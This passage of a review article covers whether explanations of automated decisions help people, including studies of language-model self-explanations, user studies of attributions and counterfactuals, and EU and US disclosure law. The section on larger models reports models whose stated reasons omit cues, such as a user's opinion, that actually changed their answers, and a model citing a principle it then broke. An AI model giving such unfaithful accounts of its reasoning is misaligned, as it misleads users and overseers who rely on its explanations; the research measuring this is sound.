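| Most influential sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |

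Chain-of-thought helped most, but much of its advantage seems to come from information about the passage. The predictor still gained 18.2 points on average when it used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers. The two questions in a pair can also be closely related. In one example, the reasoning includes the observation that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question is when that office was founded.

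The rationales written afterwards did much worse than a plain template that named one sentence. Rewording the attributions to make them more fluent removed most of their value, so a bank shouldn't assume that a well-written letter is more informative than a quotation from the file.

People may benefit less than these figures suggest. In an earlier experiment, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Language models doing the same task gained about 15 or 30 percentage points in accuracy on average, depending on their capability.

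The volunteers' comments show that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that applied directly to the second question, but a persuasive detail could mislead them. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

### Evidence from larger models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two characteristics, and for most datasets both described real records. Five language models served as predictors. Since a predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve, they calculated:

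normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised gain is the share of error that an explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 points of error, a normalised gain of 30%. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%. The normalised gain averaged 43% on diabetes cases and 6% on moral dilemmas.

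Between about 6% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 drove straight on and gave as its reason the principle of not taking action when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

A model's own explanation was also more useful than one from a different model that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making that outsiders lack.

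*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating program renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names were an important cause. Karvonen and colleagues then trained models on thousands of such investigations and asked them to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones. They included confident claims about changed inputs that were often wrong.

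They also planted cues, such as a user's opinion or a professor's suggested answer, and asked the models to explain their answers. When a user's opinion had changed the answer, Qwen3 8B mentioned it in 1% of cases, and the much larger Qwen3.5 397B never did. For cues in quiz questions, the figures were 9% and 38%, respectively.

After the same training, the larger model named the user's opinion in 61% of the cases where it had mattered, but also in 31% of those where it hadn't. The smaller model named it in more than 80% of cases whether or not the opinion had mattered, so its mentions are little evidence of influence.

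Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of privileged self-knowledge. They trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's, and neither was better at predicting itself. This doesn't necessarily contradict Mayne and colleagues, whose outside explainers had no such training. Training an outside model on thousands of another model's decisions may remove any advantage the other model has in predicting itself.

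The two studies also used very different cases. A loan application, with its short list of facts, is more like the records Mayne and colleagues used, so a lender has some reason to expect useful explanations. But a bias of two or three percentage points, like those in the loan experiment, would affect so few predictions that it could easily go unnoticed in a high average gain.

### Explaining a verdict or explaining uncertainty

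Language models can also explain their uncertainty. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment from Sun's thesis, compared such explanations with explanations of the model's verdict. For each of eight claims, 208 people saw a language model's true-or-false verdict, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents they could open. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The model was wrong about half of the claims. One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of the uncertainty, and a third read only a sentence restating the verdict and percentage.

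One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The model labeled this false, with 31% certainty. Its explanation for the verdict was that the claim misrepresented a quotation, and that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy within three years. Its explanation for the uncertainty listed wording in the evidence that raised or lowered the model's certainty.

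| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Helpfulness of the explanation (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

People found both kinds of explanation more helpful than no explanation, but the differences in how often they used the verdict were not statistically significant. They relied on the evidence more than on anything else, naming it as a basis for 68% of their decisions. People given explanations opened less of the evidence, presumably because the explanations already summarised it.

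Some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory. In the windmill example, one document's headline denied that a professor had said a windmill would "never generate" the energy invested in it. The explanation labeled this headline as contradicting the claim, but labeled words from the same headline as agreeing with the claim. If those words did lower the model's certainty, the explanation was faithful and exposed a flaw in how the model processed the evidence. The 31% figure measured how evenly the model's probabilities were spread between "true" and "false", but it was easy to misread as the chance that the verdict was right.

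## What do people take from each kind of explanation, and does it help them?

People who use automated advice at work want to know much more than how the system calculated its answer. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* reports interviews with nine doctors and five teachers, who worked through an invented case with a mock-up of an AI system. The doctors had to choose a drug dose, and the teachers had to place students in computer science courses. The paper sorts the information they wanted into 12 categories and lists 60 actions they would take with it.

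| Theme | Information participants wanted | Examples of what they would do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Which variables led to it; what other inputs would have led to | Compare it with their own knowledge; change a decision |
| How people made the system | Its technical details and accuracy; its makers' assumptions about users; where the data came from | Decide whether to use it; set expectations |
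| The user's surroundings | Trusted outside sources; the qualifications of makers and other users; what other users did; who else is involved | Check the output; consult a colleague |
| Accountability | How to get help or report a mistake; consequences for the user; consequences for patients or students | Prevent harm; talk to a patient's family |

Most of the seven kinds of content an explanation can contain belong in the first row, so an explanation limited to them would leave many of these questions open. For example, one doctor said a pain specialist's rejection of the system's advice would count for more than a junior doctor's. A teacher needed to know how soon someone would correct a reported error, because waiting a semester would leave students in the wrong class.

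Participants mentioned trusted outside sources, such as treatment guidelines and state teaching standards, more often than anything else. The mock-up may have encouraged this, since it included a search bar for such sources and many participants relied on it heavily.

Participants mentioned 2,190 mental actions, such as recognising an option or understanding what the model looks for, compared with 270 actions outside the system and 200 within it. A study that records only whether people change their decision would miss most of these actions. But a mental action isn't necessarily an improvement. One doctor said that seeing the model's variables would increase their trust in it, which is desirable only if the extra trust is warranted.

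The diabetes study by Chari and colleagues also suggests that people want information from outside the model, since clinicians needed everyday or contextual explanations more than half the time. After the session with three specialists, the researchers built a prototype, which clinicians used to examine a complicated patient case. *Explanation Ontology in Action* (2020) reports that the prototype already contained some explanations, including contrasts between drugs and traces of the reasoning in the guideline, and that the clinicians supplied others themselves.

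The everyday explanations were mainly "clinical pearls", or lessons from the clinicians' own experience. The finding is therefore partly about how clinicians explain a case, and a system might not have that knowledge. The clinicians also needed different explanations for different tasks. A trace was useful for planning treatment, published studies for criticising a plan, and a contrast for deciding between diagnoses.

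### What people read into an explanation

An explanation can be correct and still leave someone with a false belief. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. The researchers showed participants a rejected application for a higher credit limit. A neural network had calculated a score of 31 from six facts about the applicant, and approval required 50.

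Participants saw three explanations one at a time: first a SHAP feature attribution, then a counterfactual, and finally a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the score would change if one input changed and the others stayed the same. For each one, the researchers asked four questions and told participants to answer using only the information in front of them.

No explanation could answer all four questions. In the table, "shown" means that the explanation supports an answer, and each number is how many of the nine participants inferred an answer that the explanation doesn't support.

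| Question | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three inputs affected the score most? | Shown | 7 | 9 |
| Did this input raise or lower the score? | Shown | 4 | 6 |
| Would increasing this input raise or lower the score? | 4 | 1 | Shown |
| What could the applicant change to reach 50? | 3 | Shown | Shown |

Participants generally correctly read what the explanations showed. When an explanation didn't contain the answer, they rarely said so and instead made an assumption about how the explanation worked. One participant reasoned that inputs with negative contributions must be too low, so the applicant should increase them. This would be bad advice for Alex under the bank's rule, because card utilisation contributed −10 to Alex's score for being too high, and increasing it would lower the score further.

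Seven participants assumed that the inputs changed in the counterfactual were the most important ones. Suppose the bank told Alex that having no open loans would have led to approval. Alex might conclude that the loans lowered the score the most, but compared with the average applicant, they took off only 4 points, while utilisation took off 10.

All nine participants ranked the inputs by the slope or shape of their ICE curves. Like LIME's coefficients, these slopes don't show how much an input contributed. Alex's curve would be steeper for payment rate than for utilisation, although utilisation contributed more to the refusal. Participants also assumed that the curves would have the same slopes for other applicants, which is true of the bank's simple rule but may not be true of a neural network.

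Xuan and colleagues counted ICE curves as sufficient for working out how to reach a score of 50, which may have been too generous. Participants did this by adding up the effects of several changes, but in a neural network the effect of one change can depend on another, so the sum could be wrong.

The researchers call such explanations "leaky", by analogy with software that hides its inner workings but sometimes requires users to understand them. People can read a counterfactual without knowing how a program found it, but to understand why the counterfactual doesn't rank the inputs, they need to know how the program found it.

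People can also misread information that an explanation does show. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that forecasts how much care a hospital ward will need and how many staff will be absent. The 16 participants were nurses, and most also planned shifts as ward managers or assistant ward managers. A line showed the forecast for each day, and a shaded band around it showed the range of likely values. A wider band meant a less certain forecast.

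Participants were very good at finding the days when the shift plan needed changes, with average F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.96. When asked for the days with the most uncertain forecast of absences, they averaged only 0.31, or 0.50 if the display also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out. Many chose the day when the forecast band was highest rather than widest, even when a note explained how to read it.

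The band also reduced participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but many participants had misunderstood which forecasts were uncertain. Even some who understood the band didn't know how to act on it, although one planner suggested scheduling extra staff on days when absences were hard to predict.

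### Telling people what an explanation cannot show

In the credit interviews, seeing more explanations did little to correct participants' mistakes. Xuan and colleagues next showed them all three explanations together, which between them could answer every question, but participants tended to pick a favourite and use it for everything. One had used the ICE curves to rank the inputs, saw that the attribution seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the method worked. Another found the attribution confusing and ignored it.

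Participants then asked a chatbot their own questions, and it chose a suitable explanation for each one. They got the right information but often kept their earlier misunderstanding. One participant read the attribution and still believed that the inputs that a counterfactual changed were the important ones. Nothing in the chatbot's answers had corrected this inference.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that tells users why the current explanation can't answer their question, then provides one that can. For example, if someone looking at an ICE curve asks which input mattered most, the chatbot explains that the curve shows how the score responds to changes in one input, but not how much that input contributed to the current score. It then shows a feature attribution.

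The researchers tested this online with 316 people, who saw either feature attributions or ICE curves. For each type of explanation, one group got only the explanation and a short note about what it shows. A second group also had a chatbot that pointed out what the explanation couldn't show, and a third had the full version. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two practice applicants.

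Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, this time without using the chatbot. For six of the questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this.

| Help during practice | Feature attribution | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated the explanation's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
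| Chatbot that also supplied a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

All the differences between groups were statistically significant. The results suggest that people given attributions became better at distinguishing questions that had an answer from those that didn't. Their accuracy on the questions with an answer also rose, from 67.6% to about 80% with either chatbot. Answering "cannot tell" more often would have improved their results on most of the test, but not on these questions.

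No group in the experiment used a chatbot that gave another explanation without mentioning the limits of the first, so the experiment doesn't show whether stating the limits is necessary. The only evidence that it is comes from the nine interviews. The experiment also didn't include counterfactuals, so nobody has tested whether the chatbot would correct the mistake that seven of the nine interviewees made about them.

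The test was also strict, because people often already know something about the subject. Someone who sees only an attribution and says that paying more bills on time would raise the score is probably right, even though the attribution doesn't show it. The low percentages in the first row therefore show only that people didn't notice when their conclusions came from outside the explanation, not that most of those conclusions were false.

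The researchers estimated that 77.5% of the questions people asked the chatbots couldn't be answered from the displayed explanation. They used a language model to classify the questions. People who saw attributions most often asked what to change, and those who saw ICE curves asked which inputs mattered most.

Stating an explanation's limits can make it look worse. People who saw an attribution and heard only about its limits rated it as less detailed than people who saw the same attribution with the short note. A bank that wants satisfied customers therefore has a reason to leave such warnings out. The full chatbot avoided this problem, and people also found it more useful than the chatbot that only stated limits.

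### Comparisons between kinds of explanation

Several earlier experiments compared different kinds of explanation directly. In 2018, Binns and colleagues published *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, which examined whether people considered automated decisions about matters such as loans and insurance just. They compared four styles of explanation:

- how much each input influenced the decision
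- what change would have altered the decision
- a similar case from the past
- statistics about people in the same categories

The style of explanation mattered mainly when the same person saw several styles. When each person saw only one, differences between the decisions themselves obscured any effect of the explanation. Seeing only one style is closer to Alex's situation, because a rejected applicant normally gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with. The preferences people express when comparing explanations side by side may therefore be a poor guide to how they would react to a single letter.

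In 2021, van der Waa and colleagues compared rule-based and example-based explanations in a system that advised people on managing diabetes. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but neither kind of explanation led to better decisions than advice alone. Both also seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*, studied apps that suggest possible causes of a person's symptoms. They showed 750 healthy people a video in which a chatbot diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much less common disease. The chatbot gave either no explanation or one of three kinds: a list of the inputs that had influenced the diagnosis, a counterfactual, or "social proof", an appeal to other people's experience.

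The researchers expected people to prefer counterfactuals because they answer the question "why this and not that?", as everyday explanations often do. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to trust for either disease (p = 0.65 for migraine and 0.09 for temporal arteritis, where the usual threshold is 0.05). The disease mattered more. Trust differed significantly between the two diseases among people who saw the list of inputs, social proof or no explanation, and the difference narrowly missed significance among those who saw the counterfactual.

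Woodcock and colleagues conclude that explanations matter more when people know little about a disease. This is plausible, but their evidence for it is weak (p = 0.09). The experiment also measured trust, not whether people could tell a good diagnosis from a bad one, so a higher trust score would not have shown that an explanation helped them.

Newer experiments have found much the same. People have rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but they predicted a system's decisions no better with them. Showing people evidence about several options has had mixed results.

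### Do explanations improve decisions?

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them measured how often people classified cases correctly. Some compared AI advice plus explanations with no help (about 4,600 participants), and others compared advice plus explanations with the same kind of advice alone (about 7,700 participants).

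The studies used different tasks, so Haag expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 is a gain of about 5 percentage points, and an effect of 0.09 is a gain of about 1.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, compared with no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
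| AI with explanations, compared with AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Feature attributions, compared with AI alone | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples, compared with AI alone | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals, compared with AI alone | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The first row includes the benefit of the advice itself. The second row shows only the benefit of the explanations, which is so small that most of the improvement seems to come from the advice.

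Even the overall effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor random assignment or selective reporting. The average effect of adding explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

Feature attributions are the only type with a significant effect of their own, but this doesn't show that they work better than examples or counterfactuals. A direct test found no significant difference between the three types (p = 0.49), and the intervals for the other two are wide enough to include both some harm and a benefit larger than 0.11.

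Haag suggests that the best type of explanation depends on the task. In one study he cites, people used less mental effort and performed better with explanations of why a model had classified a medical image as it did than with counterfactuals. With counterfactuals, people have to imagine a different case, which may help them learn how something works but could distract them when they only need to classify an image. Differences between tasks would explain why the averages are so similar, but Haag's analysis didn't test this.

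### What the meta-analysis leaves out

The three types in the meta-analysis cover only part of what an explanation can contain. Rules are not a separate type, so the figures can't show whether quoting the rule a system applied is more useful than listing its inputs. Haag also groups anchors with counterfactuals, so the −0.02 combines the two. The meta-analysis has no type for forecasts or ranked options.

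The studies also all involved people who use a system's advice to make a decision. Alex is the person the decision was about, and wants to know whether the refusal was a mistake, whether to contest it, and what to do before applying again. An explanation that revealed the bank had recorded the wrong utilisation could help Alex a great deal, even if it didn't improve anyone's accuracy on a classification task.

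Haag excluded studies in which people tried to predict what a model would do and studies in which explanations came only after the task. This made the remaining studies easier to compare but removed much of the evidence on whether explanations help people understand a system or learn from it. The analysis also does not cover how long people took or whether they trusted the system to the right degree. The benefit of 0.09 is for accuracy only, so explanations could have larger benefits, or harms, for other purposes.

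User studies have general weaknesses that make these gaps hard to fill. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, reviewed 65 user studies and found that researchers often evaluate the system as a whole but not the explanation itself. Researchers also tend to concentrate on particular measures and often use unvalidated questionnaires. A participant who reports being satisfied may like the advice or the screen design and have hardly read the explanation.

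### Explanations and checking

The second part of the nurse-scheduling study looked at whether explanations discourage people from checking a decision for themselves. The system suggested changes to a shift plan, such as giving someone a day off when too many staff were due to work. Participants accepted or declined six suggestions without explanations and six with them, in varying order. The explanations were short phrases such as "reduction of overstaffing".

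To choose its suggestions, the system gave each plan penalty points for having too many or too few staff and for breaking working-time rules, then looked for single changes that lowered the total. Each explanation named the kind of penalty that the change reduced most, so it described something the system had calculated.

Participants wore glasses that tracked their eye movements. Rollwagen and colleagues compared how they divided their attention and what they decided:

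| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the advice (average) | 18.7% | 23.8% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan (average) | 73.2% | 65.3% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in decisions (1–7) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

The changes in attention were statistically significant, but those in acceptance and confidence were not. Rollwagen and colleagues think participants used the explanations instead of checking the plan. They compare this to an older finding that being given a reason can reassure people, whatever the reason is.

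This would be worrying in a hospital, but the evidence for it is limited. Some of the shift in attention was unavoidable because the screen with explanations had more text to read next to the advice. Participants still spent most of their time on the plan. The study also didn't compare the reasons with empty or irrelevant ones, so it can't show whether their content mattered.

Eleven participants found the explanations meaningful and useful, and several said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Yet the participants accepted almost exactly the same number of suggestions, and three hadn't noticed the explanations.

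The study also didn't measure whether participants accepted the right suggestions. Spending less time on the plan could have been sensible if the advice was good, but participants would have needed to check the plan to find a problem with bad advice. A phrase like "reduction of overstaffing" can't show, for instance, that the nurse had asked to work that day.

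## What do organisations tell the people they decide about?

EU and US laws require organisations to explain many automated decisions to the people affected. These laws mostly require organisations to disclose the rule the system applied and the inputs that affected the decision. They rarely require a counterfactual, and none of the main laws requires a precedent. In practice, people often receive only a few named factors or a stock phrase.

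### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to know the decision's significance and expected consequences for them. It mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, so lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed.

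Two judgments by the EU's Court of Justice largely settled what organisations must tell the people they decide about. In December 2023, the Court ruled that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An agency therefore can't refuse to explain such a score on the grounds that the lender makes the final decision.

The second judgment, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian mobile phone company that refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the SAFE Finance Blog, when the customer asked about her score, the agency sent her one that showed excellent creditworthiness. An Austrian court found that the agency had infringed the GDPR. In February 2022, the Vienna court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the Court of Justice of the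 European Union what the agency had to tell the customer.

The answer took three years. As summarised in the press release *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025):

- The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.
- It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.
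- Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm isn't a concise and intelligible explanation.

Under the judgment, a person may also ask how the organisation used their data to obtain "a specific result, such as a credit profile" (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). This focus on a specific result makes it harder to defend the Amsterdam appeal court's view that general weights are enough.

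If Alex's bank had to meet these requirements, it could write: "We used your on-time payment rate (90%), your card utilisation (60%) and your number of open loans (3). Paying on time raises your score, while high utilisation and open loans lower it. You would have qualified with a utilisation of 40%." This reveals neither the weights nor the required score. Langenbucher suggests in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust* that counterfactuals might be useful under the judgment, but the one in the bank's last sentence would not be enough by itself because it leaves out two of the three inputs.

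The words "actually applied" are a problem for fitted rules. LORE, for example, fits a small decision tree to a model's behaviour near one case and takes a rule from the tree. That rule may predict the model's decisions well, but the model didn't apply it. A trace or a description of the real procedure fits the wording better. It is less clear whether a bank that uses a neural network could rely on an approximate account of how the network used someone's data.

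In older guidance, the EU's data protection authorities suggest that organisations also explain why they consider the data relevant, how they build any profile of the person, and how they use that profile to reach a decision. In the guidance's example of a refused loan, the lender explains the score and the reasons for it, adds that scoring helps it lend fairly and responsibly, and says that it regularly tests its methods. The last two statements would be the same for every applicant and couldn't help anyone find a mistake in their own case.

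### Consumer credit and high-risk AI

Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right separate from the one in the GDPR. The directive's provisions apply from 20 November 2026, through national laws. The new right covers credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data, while the GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog article about explanations of AI decisions, consumers can request human intervention, give their side of the case, and ask the lender to reconsider its assessment and decision.

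They can also ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Górski points out that "logic" could mean anything from a bare statement that the bank used AI to the full set of formulas. He interprets the directive in light of the GDPR because their wording is similar, and on that reading the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should rule out both extremes.

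The directive also limits which inputs a lender may use. It requires relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. A list of inputs could therefore by itself show that a lender broke the law, for instance if the list included the consumer's friends on social media.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires organisations to explain decisions they base on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for hiring, assessing creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. The duty applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain how the system contributed to the decision and what the decision's "main elements" were.

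This could help Dana, the job applicant an employer's software ranked just below the shortlist. If a manager made the final choice, the employer could argue that the decision wasn't fully automated, so the GDPR right didn't apply. Dana could still ask under Article 86 what part the ranking played.

Article 86 matters less for Alex because it applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that the consumer credit rules displace it entirely in credit scoring. The words "only to the extent" leave some doubt, because those rules don't expressly require a bank to describe the AI system's role in its procedure.

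The date Article 86 takes effect is also open to argument. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several other provisions, including those that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them. For the systems that Article 86 covers, those provisions now apply from 2 December 2027. The regulation does not change or postpone Article 86 itself, so on a literal reading the article has applied since August 2026.

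*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the other view, that the right follows the high-risk timetable and so has practical effect only from December 2027. Article 111(2), which was also amended, supports this reading. It applies the Act to organisations using high-risk systems that were already in service before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Every high-risk system now in use was in service before that date. Dana would therefore be unwise to count on Article 86 before December 2027, and an employer that kept an old system unchanged might avoid it for longer. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make such systems comply.

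### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, cover refusals to raise a credit limit as well as refusals of new credit. A lender normally has 30 days to notify the applicant. It must either give its specific "principal reasons" or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards isn't enough.

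Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be factors that the scoring system actually used, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable as a reason. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

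Lenders usually derive the reasons from the score:

1. Calculate how many points the applicant received for each factor.
2. Subtract these from the average points of a comparison group.
3. Rank the factors by the size of the shortfall.
4. Look up the reason code for each of the top factors, and print the standard phrase that goes with it.

The commentary allows comparison with all applicants or with those who only just qualified, as well as other methods that give similar results. Suppose that applicants who only just qualify at Alex's bank average a payment rate of 92%, a utilisation of 56% and one open loan.

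| | Payment rate | Card utilisation | Open loans | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex's points | 72 | −30 | −12 | – |
| Average points, all applicants | 76 | −20 | −8 | – |
| Alex's shortfall | 4 | 10 | 4 | Card utilisation |
| Average points, applicants who just qualified | 73.6 | −28 | −4 | – |
| Alex's shortfall | 1.6 | 2 | 8 | Open loans |

Both notices would be lawful, but Alex would probably pay down the card after one and close a loan after the other. Neither would state the required score or how far short of it Alex fell.

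A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies if the lender relied on a score from a credit bureau. The lender must then give the applicant the score, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if recent credit enquiries were among them.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, published two circulars on complex models. In May 2022, it wrote that a lender can't excuse a vague notice by arguing that its model is too complicated to explain. It warned that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders relying on them must be able to validate the approximation. In September 2023, it added that lenders can't tick the nearest reason on the Bureau's sample form if that isn't the real reason. If a bank lowered someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably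 be too vague.

The Bureau can withdraw such guidance at any time, as it did with 67 documents in May 2025. But the requirement to give specific reasons is in the Act itself, so it would still apply if the Bureau withdrew a circular.

### Which kinds of content the laws require

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send users a statement of reasons when they remove a post, make it less visible or suspend an account. The statement must give the facts the platform relied on, the law or contract term it applied and why the content broke it. It must also disclose any use of automation and explain how to appeal.

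The table compares the five duties with the seven kinds of explanation content. The matches are approximate, especially for Article 86, whose "main elements" could cover several rows. A dash means the law doesn't clearly require that content.

| Content | GDPR, after Dun & Bradstreet | Consumer Credit Directive | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit refusals | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
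| Applied rules | Procedure and principles | Logic of the processing | Main elements of the decision | – | Law or contract term, and why the content broke it |
| Inputs | Which data, and how the system used them | Probably, as part of the logic | Main elements of the decision | Principal reasons | Facts relied on |
| Context | – | – | Possibly | – | Whether someone reported the content |
| Causal factors | Effect of different data, where appropriate | Effect of the processing on the decision | – | – | – |
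| Predicted future states | – | – | – | Credit bureau score, if used | – |
| Similar past cases | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ranked options | – | – | – | – | – |

In the GDPR, "envisaged consequences" are the possible effects of the processing on the person, such as losing access to credit. The term is easy to misread as meaning the system's forecasts. A credit score is a kind of forecast, although few people who receive one would recognise it as an estimate of whether they will repay.

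The empty bottom rows would matter most to people like Dana. An employer could tell her which data its software used without revealing that she had missed third place by one point. However, the British regulator's guidance on automated decisions goes beyond the text of the law and includes the alternatives considered.

### Statements of reasons on online platforms

The letters that banks send are hard to collect, but platforms must submit their statements of reasons to a public database that the European Commission launched in September 2023. In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) analysed 156 million statements from two months. TikTok made over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. Automated systems found most of the offending content and made most of the decisions, but X reported using no automation.

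In these early records, platforms almost always cited their own terms rather than a law. One of the most common categories was content outside the "scope of the platform's service", which gives a user very little idea of what was wrong with a post. The category is only part of each record, but the pattern suggests that platforms can meet a duty to state the rule they applied by naming a very broad one.

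In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a notable share of the data was inconsistent. X had the most inconsistencies, so its claim to use no automation deserves some scepticism. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal and colleagues (2024) studied 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database's structure gave platforms a lot of discretion.

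These studies all date from the database's first months, before the Commission changed the reporting format in July 2025. The database also contains the platforms' records of their statements, not the messages users saw, so a user may have received a clearer or vaguer explanation than the one recorded.

### "Why am I seeing this ad?"

Researchers can test explanations of advertisements more directly, because they can buy an ad and choose its audience. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) aimed ads at volunteers, then compared Facebook's explanations with the criteria they had used.

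The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Apart from basic details such as age and location, Facebook named at most one of the advertiser's criteria, and tended to choose the one that the most people met. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive criterion by adding a harmless one that many more people met. The user would then see a true explanation that omitted the more important criterion.

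For *What Twitter Knows* (2020), Wei and colleagues asked 231 people to download their Twitter data, including the ads they had seen and the criteria used to target each one. Advertisers often used targeting methods that earlier research had ignored, such as uploading lists of specific people. Participants considered these methods among the most invasive. They also found the researchers' ad explanations more useful and easier to understand than Twitter's own.

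Both platforms have changed since, so neither study shows what users see today. Even a complete list of criteria would explain only part of the decision. When several advertisers want to reach the same person, the platform chooses between their ads, partly by predicting how the person will respond. Explaining that choice would require giving those predictions and showing how the ads ranked.

### How legal experts judge explanations

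In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in data protection law to assess explanations of a refused loan. They contacted about 30 experts, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and held six interviews of about half an hour each.

The experts imagined that they were advising a bank whose model, trained on German credit data, refused anyone with a risk score of 0.5 or more. All nine saw a chart of the inputs that mattered most to the model in general. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual decision:

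- a SHAP feature attribution (eight experts)
- a table of two counterfactuals from a program called DiCE (six experts)
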